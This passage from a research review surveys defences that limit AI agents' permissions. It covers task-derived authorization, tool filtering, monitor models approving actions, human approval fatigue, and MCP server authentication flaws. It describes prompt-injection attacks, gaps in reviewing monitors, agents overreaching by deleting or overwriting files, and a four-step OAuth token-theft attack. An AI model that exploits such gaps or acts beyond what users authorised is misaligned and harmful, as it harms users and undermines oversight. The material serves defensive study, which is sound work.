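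There may be no single smallest set of scopes. Suppose one scope covers mail and contacts, and another covers mail and the calendar. Either lets an agent read mail, and neither contains the other, so the choice depends on whether someone has assigned a higher penalty to contacts or to the calendar. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) notes that the MiniScope paper doesn't discuss whether its answer is unique. The smallest set also depends on the agent's plan, so if a planted instruction has influenced the plan, the set may include whatever the attacker needs.

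Even the smallest scope can be too broad. Wei and Xiong point out that permission to send mail doesn't specify which mail. Sharma, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond OAuth*, argue that finer scopes can't solve this, because the right arguments for a tool call may depend on a calculation that nobody can do in advance. Their example is a request to pay a quarter of a Citi balance from a Chase account. They also distinguish a general limit from permission for a particular task. A company's $500 cap on payments would still let an agent pay $499 when the user asked it to pay $100.

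Their system, PAuth, has each web service work out for itself which calls the user's request implies. Chase receives the request and uses a language model to translate it into an expected call:

transfer(user, Citi, balance at Citi ÷ 4)

Citi signs the balance it reports, so the agent can't change it or forge a different one. If the signed balance is $400, Chase accepts a payment of $100 to Citi and refuses one of $101, or $100 to anyone else. A call that doesn't match prompts a question to the user. This check works even if an attacker completely controls the agent, because Chase relies only on the request and the signed values.

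In a benchmark that PAuth's designers built on AgentDojo, PAuth accepted all 100 legitimate tasks and blocked all 634 adversarial calls. Those calls changed an argument, used a different tool or skipped a condition in the request. Of the 100 tasks, 44 needed at least three tool calls and 26 needed at least five, so approving each call by hand would have caused many interruptions.

These excellent results depend on demanding assumptions: the user's request is unambiguous, the user reviews it carefully before sending it, and each service's model translates it correctly. Four models made no errors on the AgentDojo cases. Sharma and colleagues expect mistakes on harder requests but think nearly all of these mistakes would cause an unnecessary question, because PAuth refuses anything unexpected.

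Planted text can't change which call is expected, but it can supply a false value for that call. For example, a mail service can truthfully sign an email that contains a fraudster's account number. PAuth also reduces confidentiality, because each service has to read the request. If the engineer asked for the comparison through PAuth, the mail provider would learn what the assistant was comparing as well as where to send the comparison.

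### Risky tools that appear only when needed

An agent can't call a tool that the harness has removed. *AgenTRIM* (Betser, Bose and colleagues, 2026) audits the available tools before the agent runs, then filters them at each step of a task so that the agent sees only those it currently needs. Betser and colleagues treat excessive and insufficient permissions as one problem, since the first gives attackers more to exploit and the second causes tasks to fail. If a filter like this uses the latest tool output to judge what the agent needs, an attacker can plant text in that output to make a tool seem necessary.

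Iyer and Babu (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, base the decision on recorded facts instead. Developers describe each tool in advance by what it requires, what it produces and how risky it is. A risky tool also has a set of authorisation facts α that must be true before the agent may see it. If *s* is the set of facts established so far, a tool on the next step of the planned route is visible only if

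risk = low, or α ⊆ s

The tool for sending email, for example, requires a confirmed recipient. Until then, the harness shows the agent a safer tool that could establish this, such as a confirmation step. Only trusted steps may establish authorisation facts. The text of an email can't do so, although verified information about its sender can. If no trusted step is available, the system stops and asks for help.

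The system also chooses between routes to the same goal. It adds the number of steps to a weighted penalty for risk, where a reversible change scores 1 and an irreversible or externally visible action scores 4. At a weight of 0.5, the system still picked some short, risky routes, which it then blocked, and half the tasks that legitimately needed a risky tool failed, compared with none at a weight of 2.

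Iyer and Babu tested their system, which filters the tools an agent can see, on 182 simulated office tasks with 100 tools. An agent that could see every tool had 26 risky ones available at each step, compared with an average of 0.18 under their system. In the attack tests, they used a simple program that followed a planted instruction whenever it could see the necessary tool. Attacks always succeeded when all tools were visible, succeeded 25 percent of the time under an earlier filter that ignored risk, and never succeeded under their system. In tests with seven language models, the success rates were also 25 percent under the earlier filter and 0 percent under theirs.

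That uniformity is a reason for caution, because the 25 percent is the 20 tasks out of 80 in which the researchers had built a risky shortcut that the earlier filter would expose. The experiment confirms that the new filter works as designed, but the researchers wrote the tasks, the tools' risk levels and the attacks themselves. When they let planted text establish the authorisation facts, attacks succeeded 25 percent of the time under the new filter too.

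The filter also doesn't check the arguments of tool calls. In one task, the user wants to reply to an email from Dana. Reading that email confirms the recipient and makes the mail tool visible, but the filter doesn't stop the agent from sending the reply to someone else. Iyer and Babu say their method doesn't prevent this. The filter would work best with a rule like Progent's that fixes the address.

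### Authority for helpers and authority left over

When an agent gives part of a task to a helper, it must also decide what the helper is allowed to do. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026) describes CapScope, a harness for coding agents that sets an upper limit on permissions for the whole task before the model can see any files or tool output. A model predicts what the task will require, and ordinary code checks the prediction and turns it into the limit. The main agent later proposes permissions for each helper, which must fall within the limit. Planted text might still lead the main agent to give a helper more permissions than it needs, but it can't raise the limit.

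In a more drastic design, one agent reads and another acts. Cheng and Tsao (2026), in *Agent Privilege Separation in OpenClaw*, divided the tools between two agents on OpenClaw, an open-source agent platform. They collected 649 prompt-injection attacks that had succeeded against a single agent. Two of these (0.31 percent) succeeded against the pair, and none did when the agents also had to communicate in a fixed data format. With the format alone, 14.18 percent succeeded. Since the researchers selected attacks that worked on a single agent, the test doesn't measure how well the pair would resist attacks written for it.

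A permission can also outlast its purpose. The assistant might need the mail tool for one message and still have it an hour later. *CreepScope* (2026) measures this leftover authority and points out that correct decisions about each call don't guarantee least privilege over time.

*Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* proposes making permissions expire and giving the planner a reason to return them early. An agent starts with a small baseline set of permissions. It can borrow more for a limited time, within bounds its owner sets, by drawing on a budget that gradually refills. The planner sees how much of the budget each option would use and how much its unused permissions are using. When a permission expires or the budget runs out, the agent returns to the baseline.

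The paper's example is a coding assistant with an ordinary GitHub token. The token gives it about 40 tools that work in every repository its user can access, and 16 of them can make changes. To summarise the open issues in one repository, the assistant needs just two read-only tools. But permanently restricting it to those two would not work, because its next task might be to repair code.

The price depends on the power of the permission and on how close the agent is to a forbidden combination. The paper suggests weights of 1 for reading, 3 for writing and 9 for changing settings or other people's access. It then applies a multiplier

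s = 1 / (1 − φ)

where φ is the share of a forbidden combination that the agent would have. Under Meta's Rule of Two, an agent with one of the three properties has a multiplier of 1.5, and an agent with two has a multiplier of 3. With all three the multiplier would be infinite, and the system refuses the request. Giving a permission back doesn't reset this count, because the agent may still have private data or a stranger's text in its context.

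The owner sets the bounds on the agent's permissions, the organisation's security staff define the forbidden combinations, and software outside the model enforces both. A planner misled by planted text could still borrow any permission within these limits until it ran out of budget, but it could not obtain any outside them.

Nobody has tested the proposal yet. A planner has no incentive of its own to save its budget, so developers would have to supply that incentive. The paper leaves open whether planners would use the prices reliably.

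### Measuring the privilege a defence leaves open

An attack test records only what the agent tried to do. If the agent in the rent example ignored the planted instruction, the test would count the attack as a failure, even if the defence would have allowed the redirected payment and a later attacker could still exploit that permission. Zhou and Zhang therefore want evaluations to cover both the agent's behaviour and the unauthorised effects that remain possible.

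Ajar, by the same four researchers who designed PAuth, measures this directly. It takes the correct solution for each of AgentDojo's 97 tasks and stops at every point where an agent could act. At each point, it tests the defence with calls that the task needs and calls that it doesn't, such as a payment to the wrong account or an unnecessary balance check. No agent runs during these 10,471 tests, so a permissive policy can't appear strict just because the model is cautious.

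Leakage is the share of unneeded calls that the defence allows, weighted by the harm they could do:

leakage = (total weight of unneeded calls allowed) / (total weight of unneeded calls)

The weights are 1 for a harmless read, 3 for a reversible action that affects other people, 9 for an irreversible action that affects only the user, and 27 for an irreversible action that affects other people or money. Sufficiency is the share of needed calls that the defence allows, averaged over tasks. A defence that blocks every call gets a perfect leakage score but zero sufficiency, so neither figure means much alone.

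The table shows results for five defences with Claude Sonnet 5 writing the policies or making the decisions. CaMeL writes its whole program before reading any data. AC4A has a model write a policy for each task. Permission Assistant and Claude Code's Auto mode have a model judge each call separately. The last two rows are reference points the researchers built from the correct solutions.

| Defence | Leakage | Sufficiency | Legitimate calls refused | Planted attacks allowed | Change in task completion |
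|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission Assistant | 8.1% | 96.1% | 8.8% | 25 of 609 | −11.3 points |
| CaMeL | 9.0% | 70.0% | 41.5% | 16 of 609 | −21.6 points |
| Progent | 10.3% | 90.2% | 22.7% | 34 of 609 | 0.0 points |
| AC4A | 11.1% | 71.5% | 30.9% | 46 of 609 | −35.1 points |
| Claude Code Auto mode | 30.1% | – | 1.3–2.5% | 74 of 581 | −3.4 points |
| List of tool names | 35.5% | 100% | – | 99 of 609 | – |
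| List of exact arguments | 0.2% | 91% | – | 1 of 609 | – |

Progent and AC4A had almost the same leakage, but agents completed 87.6 percent of tasks with Progent and 50.5 percent with AC4A. CaMeL allowed few attacks partly because it refused so much legitimate work. Auto mode had by far the highest leakage of the five, but it is meant to block calls that are destructive, irreversible or outside the user's declared environment, not every call a task doesn't need. It refused almost no legitimate calls, although the researchers could score it on only 316 of the 1,432.

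In the rent task, the correct call changed the payment to 1,200. Progent and AC4A allowed that call but would also have allowed the agent to set the rent to 0, which is an example of leakage. CaMeL refused both calls. Permission Assistant and Auto mode allowed the correct amount and refused 0.

A list of permitted tool names left 35.5 percent leakage, while a list of exact arguments left almost none, so it matters which arguments an agent can use as well as which tools it can call. The result suggests that current defences could be much tighter without refusing more needed calls, although the list of exact arguments isn't a practical defence itself because someone has to know the correct arguments in advance.

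The figures can't reliably rank the first four defences because their margins of error overlap. Leakage ranged from 9.6 to 13.6 percent across three identical runs of AC4A because the model wrote different policies each time. Deciding what a task needs also takes some judgement. AgentDojo's checks confirmed only 27 percent of the labels, and the rest came from the researchers' rules. Ajar counts a call as unneeded if the standard solution doesn't use that tool, even if the agent could finish the task with it. Yang and colleagues had a related problem when they built their benchmark of over-privileged choices. *Incomparable Minima* reports that they discarded cases where it was unclear which tool had more privilege.

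Attack success rates could not have distinguished these defences, because AgentDojo's standard attack never succeeded even against the researchers' undefended agent. Progent reported an attack success rate of 1.0 percent in its own tests, while Ajar found that Progent would allow 34 of 609 planted attacks, or 5.6 percent. The two papers used different models and also measured different things. Ajar counts every attack that the policy would allow if the agent attempted it.

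The average share of needed calls allowed can hide how many tasks false denials affect. Progent allowed 90.2 percent of needed calls, but it allowed every needed call in only 70 of the 92 tasks that the researchers could grade this way. CaMeL did so in 37 of the 92. A single refusal can end a task, but an agent sometimes finds another way to complete it. This may be why Progent's refusals didn't lower its completion rate.

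There is much less evidence about delay and the burden on users. All five defences call a language model, yet Sharma and colleagues didn't measure the extra time or money. Iyer and Babu found that their filter used about 17 percent more tokens per task than the earlier one. Shi and colleagues found that only 6 percent of Progent's policy updates needed approval. That is encouraging, but users would also want to know how many requests to expect in a day, and a low number helps only if they read the requests before approving them.

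### Misuse of a permission the task needs

The list of exact arguments stopped all but one of the 609 attacks because AgentDojo's attackers nearly always want something that the user's task doesn't require. A real attacker can instead target an action that is part of the task. For example, if someone forges the landlord's notice, doing what the user asked means setting the rent to the forged amount, and a policy that allows exactly that call would help carry out the fraud.

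Shi and colleagues accept that Progent can't stop attacks of this kind. They left two of AgentDojo's travel attacks out of their tests because these only persuade the agent to choose a different hotel, which it is allowed to do. They argue that such attacks are unrealistic, since an attacker who controls the information could simply change it, and even a person would be fooled. This argument is persuasive if the attacker controls the whole hotel listing, but less so if the attacker can only add a review.

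In the engineer's errand, the tightest useful policy allows one email to the partner but leaves the body unrestricted, because the assistant has to write it. A sentence planted in one of the papers could still reverse the comparison's conclusion while the tool, recipient and number of messages all complied with the policy.

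## Studies of the people who approve actions and write permissions

When no rule can decide whether an action is right, most agents ask a person. Several of the defences above depend on that person's answer, and the tests of FlowSh and SPIDES assumed that the answer was always right. Real approvers are much less reliable. In one experiment, about 86 percent of people approved a dangerous command placed among routine requests.

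### What an approval rate shows

Claude Code used to prompt users for approval by default before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accept 93 percent of these prompts and stop paying close attention over time. Anthropic's later post *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the approval rate at 97 percent.

Neither figure measures how many bad requests people approve, because most requests may deserve approval. If one request in 500 is dangerous, a user who refuses every dangerous request will have an approval rate only 0.2 percentage points lower than one who approves them all, assuming they treat the other requests alike. People also refuse harmless requests because they want the job done differently. The rise from 93 to 97 percent doesn't prove that users became more careless, since the agent may have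 started making better requests.

Anthropic also reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. Users may read plans more carefully, but a plan also contains more to disagree with, and someone who has just accepted a plan has good reason to approve its steps.

By June 2026, 49.5 percent of active command-line users had written a rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Many of these rules allow anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which in practice is almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) connects this habit to real damage, since in 80 of the 290 incident reports it analyses, the user had let the agent's actions through automatically.

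### One dangerous command among routine ones

Researchers need to know which requests are bad to measure how often people catch them. Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one permission prompt changed to a clearly dangerous command, which had no effect if approved.

The testers refused the dangerous commands 143 times, or 13.6 percent of the time. Auto mode, in which a second model reviews the agent's actions, blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. It blocked 800 that testers had approved and would have allowed 6 that they had refused. Testers refused about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts. This drop is much better evidence of fatigue than the approval rate, although testers who got through 50 prompts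 may have been quicker to approve commands from the start.

Anthropic published these results to justify making auto mode the default. The testers also weren't working on their own code, so approving a dangerous command did them no harm. Developers guarding their own files would probably do better. But the commands in the test were clearly dangerous, and many dangerous commands in real work are harder to recognise.

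People sometimes catch harmful actions in real work. Anthropic built a test set of 52 Claude Code actions that went beyond what the user wanted, and some came from sessions where an employee had refused the permission request. The set doesn't show how many similar actions employees approved.

### What developers say they do

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more. Of the 107 who answered the questions about permissions, 47.7 percent reported reading requests carefully, 33.6 percent skimming them and 20.6 percent approving them by default. About three-quarters look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges. One interviewee described an agent that asked to delete the computer's C drive, and said they ask agents to explain any proposed deletion and prefer to do it themselves.

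Developers who review an agent's code carefully don't always review its actions carefully. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers about seven types of agent action, such as reading secrets or using the internet. Among those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code, 61 percent often approved at least one type of action without close review. Among the rest, 67 percent did, a difference that could be due to chance.

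Developers who knew about the risks didn't report being more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70 percent often approved something without close review, compared with 43 percent of those who hadn't. The gap remained after the researchers adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents. Developers of safety-critical systems also reported less scrutiny than others for six of the seven types. These results are self-reported and don't establish causation, but they give little support to the idea that warning people about agents will make them better approvers.

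### A second model as approver

*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026) finds that, in five commercial agents, the only alternative to constant permission requests tends to be another AI model. Claude Code's auto mode began as a research preview in March 2026, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026). *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) now lists it as the default starting mode on every plan.

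As Anthropic describes the design, reading files and editing them within the project need no review. For most other actions, a fast filter decides whether to allow or block the action, erring towards blocking. If the filter blocks it, the model reviews the action again with more reasoning. The reviewing model receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the tools' output. The agent therefore can't persuade it to make a bad decision, and text planted in a web page can't reach it directly. However, the reviewer often can't tell where a detail came from. For example, if the agent tries to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the reviewer can't tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or made it up.

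The second stage makes the system much less annoying but also less safe:

| Test by Anthropic | Filter alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked (10,000 real calls) | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Overeager actions missed (52 real cases) | 6.6% | 17% |
| Data leaks missed (1,000 artificial cases) | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The 17 percent figure represents about nine actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 9 to 30 percent. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but misjudged what the user had agreed to. For example, a request to "clean up" a proposed code change doesn't authorise the agent to overwrite the project's history. Anthropic says auto mode shouldn't replace careful human review of high-stakes systems.

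An outside test, *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026), produced a far worse figure. It used 128 requests with a clear aim but a vague target, scope or level of risk. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* of the paper gives a miss rate of 81.0 percent across 253 actions that changed something, largely because file edits never reached the reviewing model. The requests were ambiguous on purpose, so the rate isn't an estimate for everyday work. The result does show that a good reviewer helps little if the rules let too many actions skip review.

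In prompt injection tests that Anthropic commissioned from Trajectory Labs, attacks on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 19.03 percent of the time when it had full access and 5.83 percent when a model reviewed its actions. No attack succeeded against Claude models in auto mode, but only 0.09 percent succeeded without it, so the test could reveal little about how much auto mode helped.

Most reviewing models, like most people, judge a command by its text, which may not reveal its effects. For example, `make clean` might delete temporary files in one folder and the source code in another. *Shall We Approve?* (Wu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) therefore introduces CAPER, which first runs each command in a sandbox. A model then reads a short report of the files changed, secrets read and connections attempted. If the model approves, CAPER keeps the result. Otherwise, it restores the earlier state.

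With CAPER, harm occurred in 6.7 percent of 682 tasks from the SABER benchmark, compared with 14.8 to 21.2 percent with six existing systems. The researchers also built 102 tasks in which an innocent-looking tool secretly deleted or overwrote a file. Harm occurred in 7.8 percent of these with CAPER and in at least 35.3 percent with the existing systems. The researchers paired each of these tasks with one that used the same command and a harmless tool, and CAPER blocked only 1.0 percent of the harmless versions. Like FlowSh, CAPER can't undo network requests, so it cuts off the network during the trial run.

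### Rules that users write themselves

People might do better at setting a few rules in advance than at answering dozens of questions. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested this with 113 people in the United States who didn't work in software. Each supervised an assistant through the same simulated day of email, travel and errands. Of the assistant's 18 actions, 11 were necessary for the assigned tasks and 7 were overreach, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

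One group approved or refused every action. A second group saw only the actions a model had flagged. The third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing something, deleting something and reading private information.

| | Approve every action | Model screens first | Own rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 34 | 44 | 35 |
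| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Overreach approved when prompted | 40.3% | 46.1% | 66.8% |
| Total time, including writing rules | 142 s | 120 s | 129 s |

The people who wrote their own rules blocked the least. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they had to make most decisions during the day, and they usually said yes. They individually approved 133 of the 148 overreach actions that went ahead in this group. Even for private information, where "never" would have blocked only overreach, 23 of the 35 participants chose "ask".

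The model flagged all seven overreach actions, but people then approved nearly half of them. A reviewing model that refers flagged actions to a person therefore prevents overreach only when that person rejects them.

It isn't clear why the third group approved so much. People who had chosen "never" for an action saw no prompt for it, so the people left to answer were more permissive, but this can't be the whole explanation. For the lounge pass, 19 of the 31 people who saw the prompt approved it. Even if the four who didn't see it would all have refused, the rate would be 54 percent, compared with 32 percent in the group that was asked to approve every action. Perhaps writing the rules made people feel they had already dealt with the risk, but Yan didn't ask for their reasons.

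The main weakness is that nothing real was at stake. An action also counted as "overreach" just because the task didn't call for it, and some participants may have welcomed the help. In the third group, for example, all 31 people who were asked about calling the airport to confirm the flight approved the call. Yan also added people to this group after random assignment had ended, although the result was similar without them. After correction for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the third and first groups was statistically reliable.

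A real product would also have to work out which rule applies to each tool. Yan built a model-based classifier for this, separate from the experiment. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14 percent of the tools the rules should have covered.

### Predicting what a user would allow

An agent can also ask for permission less often by learning from a user's earlier answers. In *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*, Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 203 people in the United States to imagine training a personal assistant. For a series of requests, such as retrieving tax details, participants chose whether the assistant should share each piece of data always, just this once, not this time or never. A quarter of the permission questions included data that the task didn't need, and every question carried a warning that this could happen.

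Ninety-seven percent of participants shared something unnecessary at least once. They shared about 78 percent of the unnecessary items they mistakenly thought were necessary, and about 38 percent of those they correctly judged unnecessary. They were more careful with sensitive data, and refused to give a social security number in 46.3 percent of cases where the task needed one.

The researchers then built a predictor that combined a language model given the user's past choices with a method that finds people who chose similarly. It predicted 85.1 percent of choices correctly, but allowed 15.2 percent of the requests that users would have refused. When it answered only the quarter of requests it was most confident about, its accuracy rose to 94.4 percent, but the user would have to answer the other three-quarters.

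With no history for a user, accuracy was 66.9 percent. Always predicting that the user would share would have been slightly more accurate, because 69 percent of the choices in the data were to share. Including the user's answers to one to four earlier requests raised accuracy to 77.7 percent.

The participants made hypothetical choices, and the predictor was tested only on the firm ones, "always" and "never". People who want to decide case by case are probably harder to predict. The more basic weakness is that even a perfect predictor would share whatever its user would have shared, including things the task doesn't need. If a product learned from everyday clicks, it could also mistake fatigue for a preference, which Salerno and colleagues warn against.

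### What to ask, and how often

A person can't judge a request without knowing what it will do. Yet most approval prompts in deployed products show a raw command on a single line, according to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026). In the engineer's errand, such a prompt might read `python3 compare.py`, when the person is really deciding whether to send four pages of the design document outside the company. CAPER's results show that information about effects helps a reviewing model, but the evidence that it helps people is weaker. Wu, Wermke and colleagues found that developers who inspect line-by-line changes to code were less likely to approve four of the riskier types of action without scrutiny, but those developers may simply be more careful people.

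Describing an action's effect isn't enough. Yan's prompts gave the data, recipient or amount in plain language, and people who had to approve every action still let through 40 percent of the overreach. Salerno and colleagues recommend that prompts make it clearer when the user never asked for an action or when nobody can undo it. They also want users to be able to reject a whole approach, so that the agent doesn't return with a slightly different command for the same thing.

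The decline over 50 prompts is a good reason to ask less often, and information-flow tracking can help. FlowSh used it to cut approval requests 5- to 23-fold. Fewer prompts didn't improve people's decisions in Yan's experiment, but 18 actions may be too few for fatigue to matter much. Yan suggests that after several approvals for the same recipient, the system could offer a rule for that recipient alone and ask the user to confirm it. Yan also suggests a short countdown for reversible actions, so the user could cancel them but wouldn't have to approve them. Both ideas fit Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of psychological acceptability, but Yan didn't test either.

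### Responsibility for a wrong yes

Formally, a user's approval authorizes the action. Zhou and Zhang define an approval as an explicit confirmation that permits a sensitive operation or expands what the agent may do. Yan notes that participants who approved overreach hadn't broken their own rules, because "ask" left the decision to them. On this view, the user is responsible for the result.

*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* instead argues that the design has to allow for human error, since users misunderstand prompts and administrators set policies too loosely. This view is fairer when the prompt was one of dozens and showed only a command. A company that knows most people will approve a clearly dangerous command can't reasonably count their approval as a safeguard. Users are more to blame when prompts are rare and state the consequence plainly.

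Assigning blame also requires a record of what happened. In a survey by Wu, Wermke and colleagues, only 20 percent of developers said they log or audit their agents' actions, so many teams may struggle to establish who approved what after an accident.

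## Measurements of permissions and credentials in deployed systems

A careless approval does less damage if the agent's credentials (the passwords, keys and tokens it uses to reach other services) allow very little. They often allow far more than the task needs, and many of the services that agents connect to require no credentials. Companies and governments have published plenty of advice on fixing these problems, but very little evidence of how well it works.

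### Remote MCP servers without authentication

An MCP server is a program that offers tools to agents. Some run on the user's computer, while remote servers run elsewhere on the internet and often connect agents to online accounts, databases or company software. If a remote server doesn't authenticate its callers, anyone who finds its address can use its tools.

Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A First Measurement Study on Authentication Security in Real-World Remote MCP Servers*, looked for remote MCP servers using FOFA and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected devices and services. They found 28,715 candidate addresses, sent each one the message that opens an MCP session, and kept the 7,973 that replied correctly. They checked a random 100 of these by hand and found one false match.

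Of the 7,973 servers, 3,233 (40.55 percent) let anyone use their tools, 2,312 (29.00 percent) required a fixed token or key, and 2,428 (30.45 percent) used OAuth.

A server without a login can be harmless if it has little to protect, as with a tool that reports the weather. Zhou and colleagues examined a random sample of open servers, and most were tests or demonstrations. But one was a company's customer database, meant for internal use, which let anyone query more than 5,000 records with names, phone numbers and addresses. The researchers don't report how many open servers they examined, so the share that exposes real data is unknown.

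The search also didn't cover servers behind firewalls, on private networks or on users' own computers. The 41 percent therefore describes publicly indexed servers, not all the servers that agents use.

In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) drew on eleven sources in July 2026 and found that 91.8 percent of 414 servers lacked OAuth. A server without OAuth may still require a key, so this figure is comparable to the first study's 69.55 percent rather than to the 41 percent. Padilla also counted 687 tools that offered shell commands without access controls.

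Any such count goes out of date quickly. Of the 464 servers that Padilla confirmed in one round, 41.6 percent had disappeared three days later. Padilla takes this as a sign that developers deploy servers without a security review. It could also mean that many were only temporary tests.

### Flaws in servers that use OAuth

A server that requires a login can still give access to the wrong person. Under OAuth, the agent's software sends the user's browser to a login page. Once the user approves, the login service sends a one-time code to a callback address, and the software exchanges the code for a token. Traditionally, a developer registers the software and its callback address in advance. MCP servers have to work with many different agents, so many offer dynamic client registration, which lets any program register itself.

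An attacker can exploit this in four steps:

1. The attacker registers a program whose callback address is the attacker's own website.
2. The attacker sends the victim a link to the genuine login page.
3. The victim logs in and approves the request.
4. The login service sends the code to the attacker, who exchanges it for a token and can then use the victim's account through the server's tools.

Zhou and colleagues tested 119 servers for nine types of flaw and found at least one in every server. The table shows the four most common flaws.

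| Flaw | What goes wrong | Servers affected |
|---|---|---|
| Open registration | Anyone can register a program with any callback address | 114 |
| Weak PKCE | The server doesn't insist on PKCE, a check that the program using a code is the one that requested it | 81 |
| Hidden callback | The approval page doesn't show where the code will go | 72 |
| Open redirect | The server accepts a callback address that differs from the registered one | 28 |

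The other five types each affected between 3 and 12 servers. The paper reports 325 flaws in total, but its counts for the nine types add up to 335.

Zhou and colleagues drew the 119 servers from the 1,118 OAuth servers that advertised dynamic registration, because testing the others would have required registering with each one by hand. They removed duplicates, servers that turned out to need no login, and 573 that they couldn't test, including 316 with strict company access controls. The final sample was therefore not random. It was about 5 percent of all the OAuth servers, left out many of the best-guarded ones, and consisted entirely of servers with dynamic registration, the feature in which the most common flaw occurs.

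The finding that every server had a flaw therefore holds for the sample but may not hold for OAuth servers in general. Registration isn't the only problem, since 102 of the 119 servers had weak PKCE, a hidden callback or both.

The attack above works only if a victim follows a link and approves a request, and the researchers stopped before taking over anyone's real account, so these flaws are not evidence that 119 accounts were stolen. Their reports to suppliers led to nine entries in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities, seven of them for open registration.

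OAuth was hard to implement correctly long before MCP. Zhou and colleagues cite an earlier study in which 97 of 100 ordinary OAuth providers left at least one known threat unaddressed. MCP's rapid changes probably made it harder. The first MCP specification, in November 2024, did not require authentication for remote servers. A revision four months later adopted OAuth, and another in November 2025 made dynamic registration a fallback.

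Authentication is still optional in the Model Context Protocol. The US National Security Agency (NSA) notes in *Model Context Protocol (MCP)* (2026) that the protocol doesn't require a server to link a session to an identity and sets no rules for refreshing or revoking tokens. The NSA assessed the November 2025 version, and a newer one appeared in July 2026.

### Permissions that agents inherit

A server can identify its caller correctly and still let the caller do too much. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* cites two measurements of how common this is. Koishybayev and colleagues found in a 2022 study that 99.8 percent of 447,000 GitHub workflows (automated jobs that build and test code) had more privileges than they needed. Microsoft reported in 2023 that the accounts of people and programs it analyzed across several cloud services used only 1 percent of their permissions.

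The first figure is the share of workflows with any excess permissions, however few. The second measures the size of the excess but counts harmless and dangerous permissions equally. Some unused permissions are also there for good reason, such as restoring a system after a failure. Microsoft published its figure in a post about new features of its own identity products, so it had an interest in making the problem look large.

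Both measurements are several years old and neither is about agents, but they are relevant because agents usually work through accounts and tokens that people set up for themselves or for ordinary software. For example, the coding assistant described earlier gets about 40 tools from one ordinary GitHub token.

GitHub already offers narrower access tokens. A user can create one that only reads a single repository, and a registered app can obtain tokens that expire after an hour and cover only named repositories and permissions. But somebody has to issue another token whenever the next task needs different access, and a broad token avoids that interruption. Research systems that derive narrow permissions from a task are designed to remove this manual step.

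### A credential for each task

OpenAI's enterprise guide, from August 2026, recommends issuing credentials for a task instead of lending an agent somebody's account. For a company whose agent processes invoices, the procedure would go roughly like this:

1. The company gives the agent its own identity, separate from any employee's, and records what software it consists of.
2. An employee asks the agent to process the approved invoices. This creates a task token that identifies the employee and the running copy of the agent, and states what the task permits.
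3. When the agent needs the payment system, the harness exchanges the task token for a credential that works only there, only for the permitted action and only for a short time.
4. A credential manager stores any long-lived secrets and keeps them out of the model's context.
5. The payment system checks the credential and applies its own rules, such as a spending limit.
6. Network rules restrict which outside addresses the agent can contact.
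7. When the task ends, the remaining access expires.

To prevent the unauthorised subscription renewal described earlier, OpenAI would limit the invoice agent's authority to the task and require separate approval for new commitments.

This works only if the token is specific enough. A token that allows payments below a limit to approved suppliers would also allow the renewal. To block it, the token would have to list the approved invoices so that the payment system could refuse any other payment. OpenAI doesn't explain how a company should derive such a list from an employee's request.

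The measures also protect against different things, and a separate identity mainly helps a company find out what happened. The OpenID Foundation (2026), which develops login standards, told the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) that when an agent logs in as a person, no one can tell the two apart from an audit log. Its members reported private equity firms whose assistants used partners' logins to study possible mergers, and insurers whose agents decided claims while logged in as human adjusters. These are anecdotes, but they involve confidential work where a company would want to know who did what.

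Short-lived credentials limit the damage from theft. MCP servers typically accept bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them, so a stolen token works until it expires or someone revokes it. A short lifetime does much less against a misled agent, which can misuse a valid credential straight away. OpenAI warns that ending a task might leave its tokens valid, and that revoking a token doesn't stop work already under way, so a response team has to end the task and revoke its tokens.

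Keeping secrets out of the context has a similar limit. Planted text can't make a model reveal a password it has never seen, but it can still lead the model to request an action for which the harness supplies the password.

Limits on outgoing traffic prevent some of the misuse that an agent's credentials allow. The NSA recommends a filtering proxy that lists the exact addresses and methods an MCP system may use to reach outsiders. This stops an agent from sending the company's invoices to an unknown website, but not from sending them through a permitted service, such as the company's own email.

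### Confidential computing

Agents often run on rented machines, whose operators could in principle read credentials and documents from memory. Confidential computing uses processors that isolate and encrypt a program's memory while the program runs, so the operator and other software on the machine can't read that memory directly.

The processor can also produce an attestation, a signed record of the software it has loaded. A company's credential manager can check the attestation and release the payment credentials only to an approved version of the harness. If an administrator had altered the harness to copy invoices, the manager would withhold the credentials. This makes the agent's identity more reliable because it depends on the software actually running, not just on a key that someone might have copied. But the processor and its maker's signing keys become part of the trusted computing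 base.

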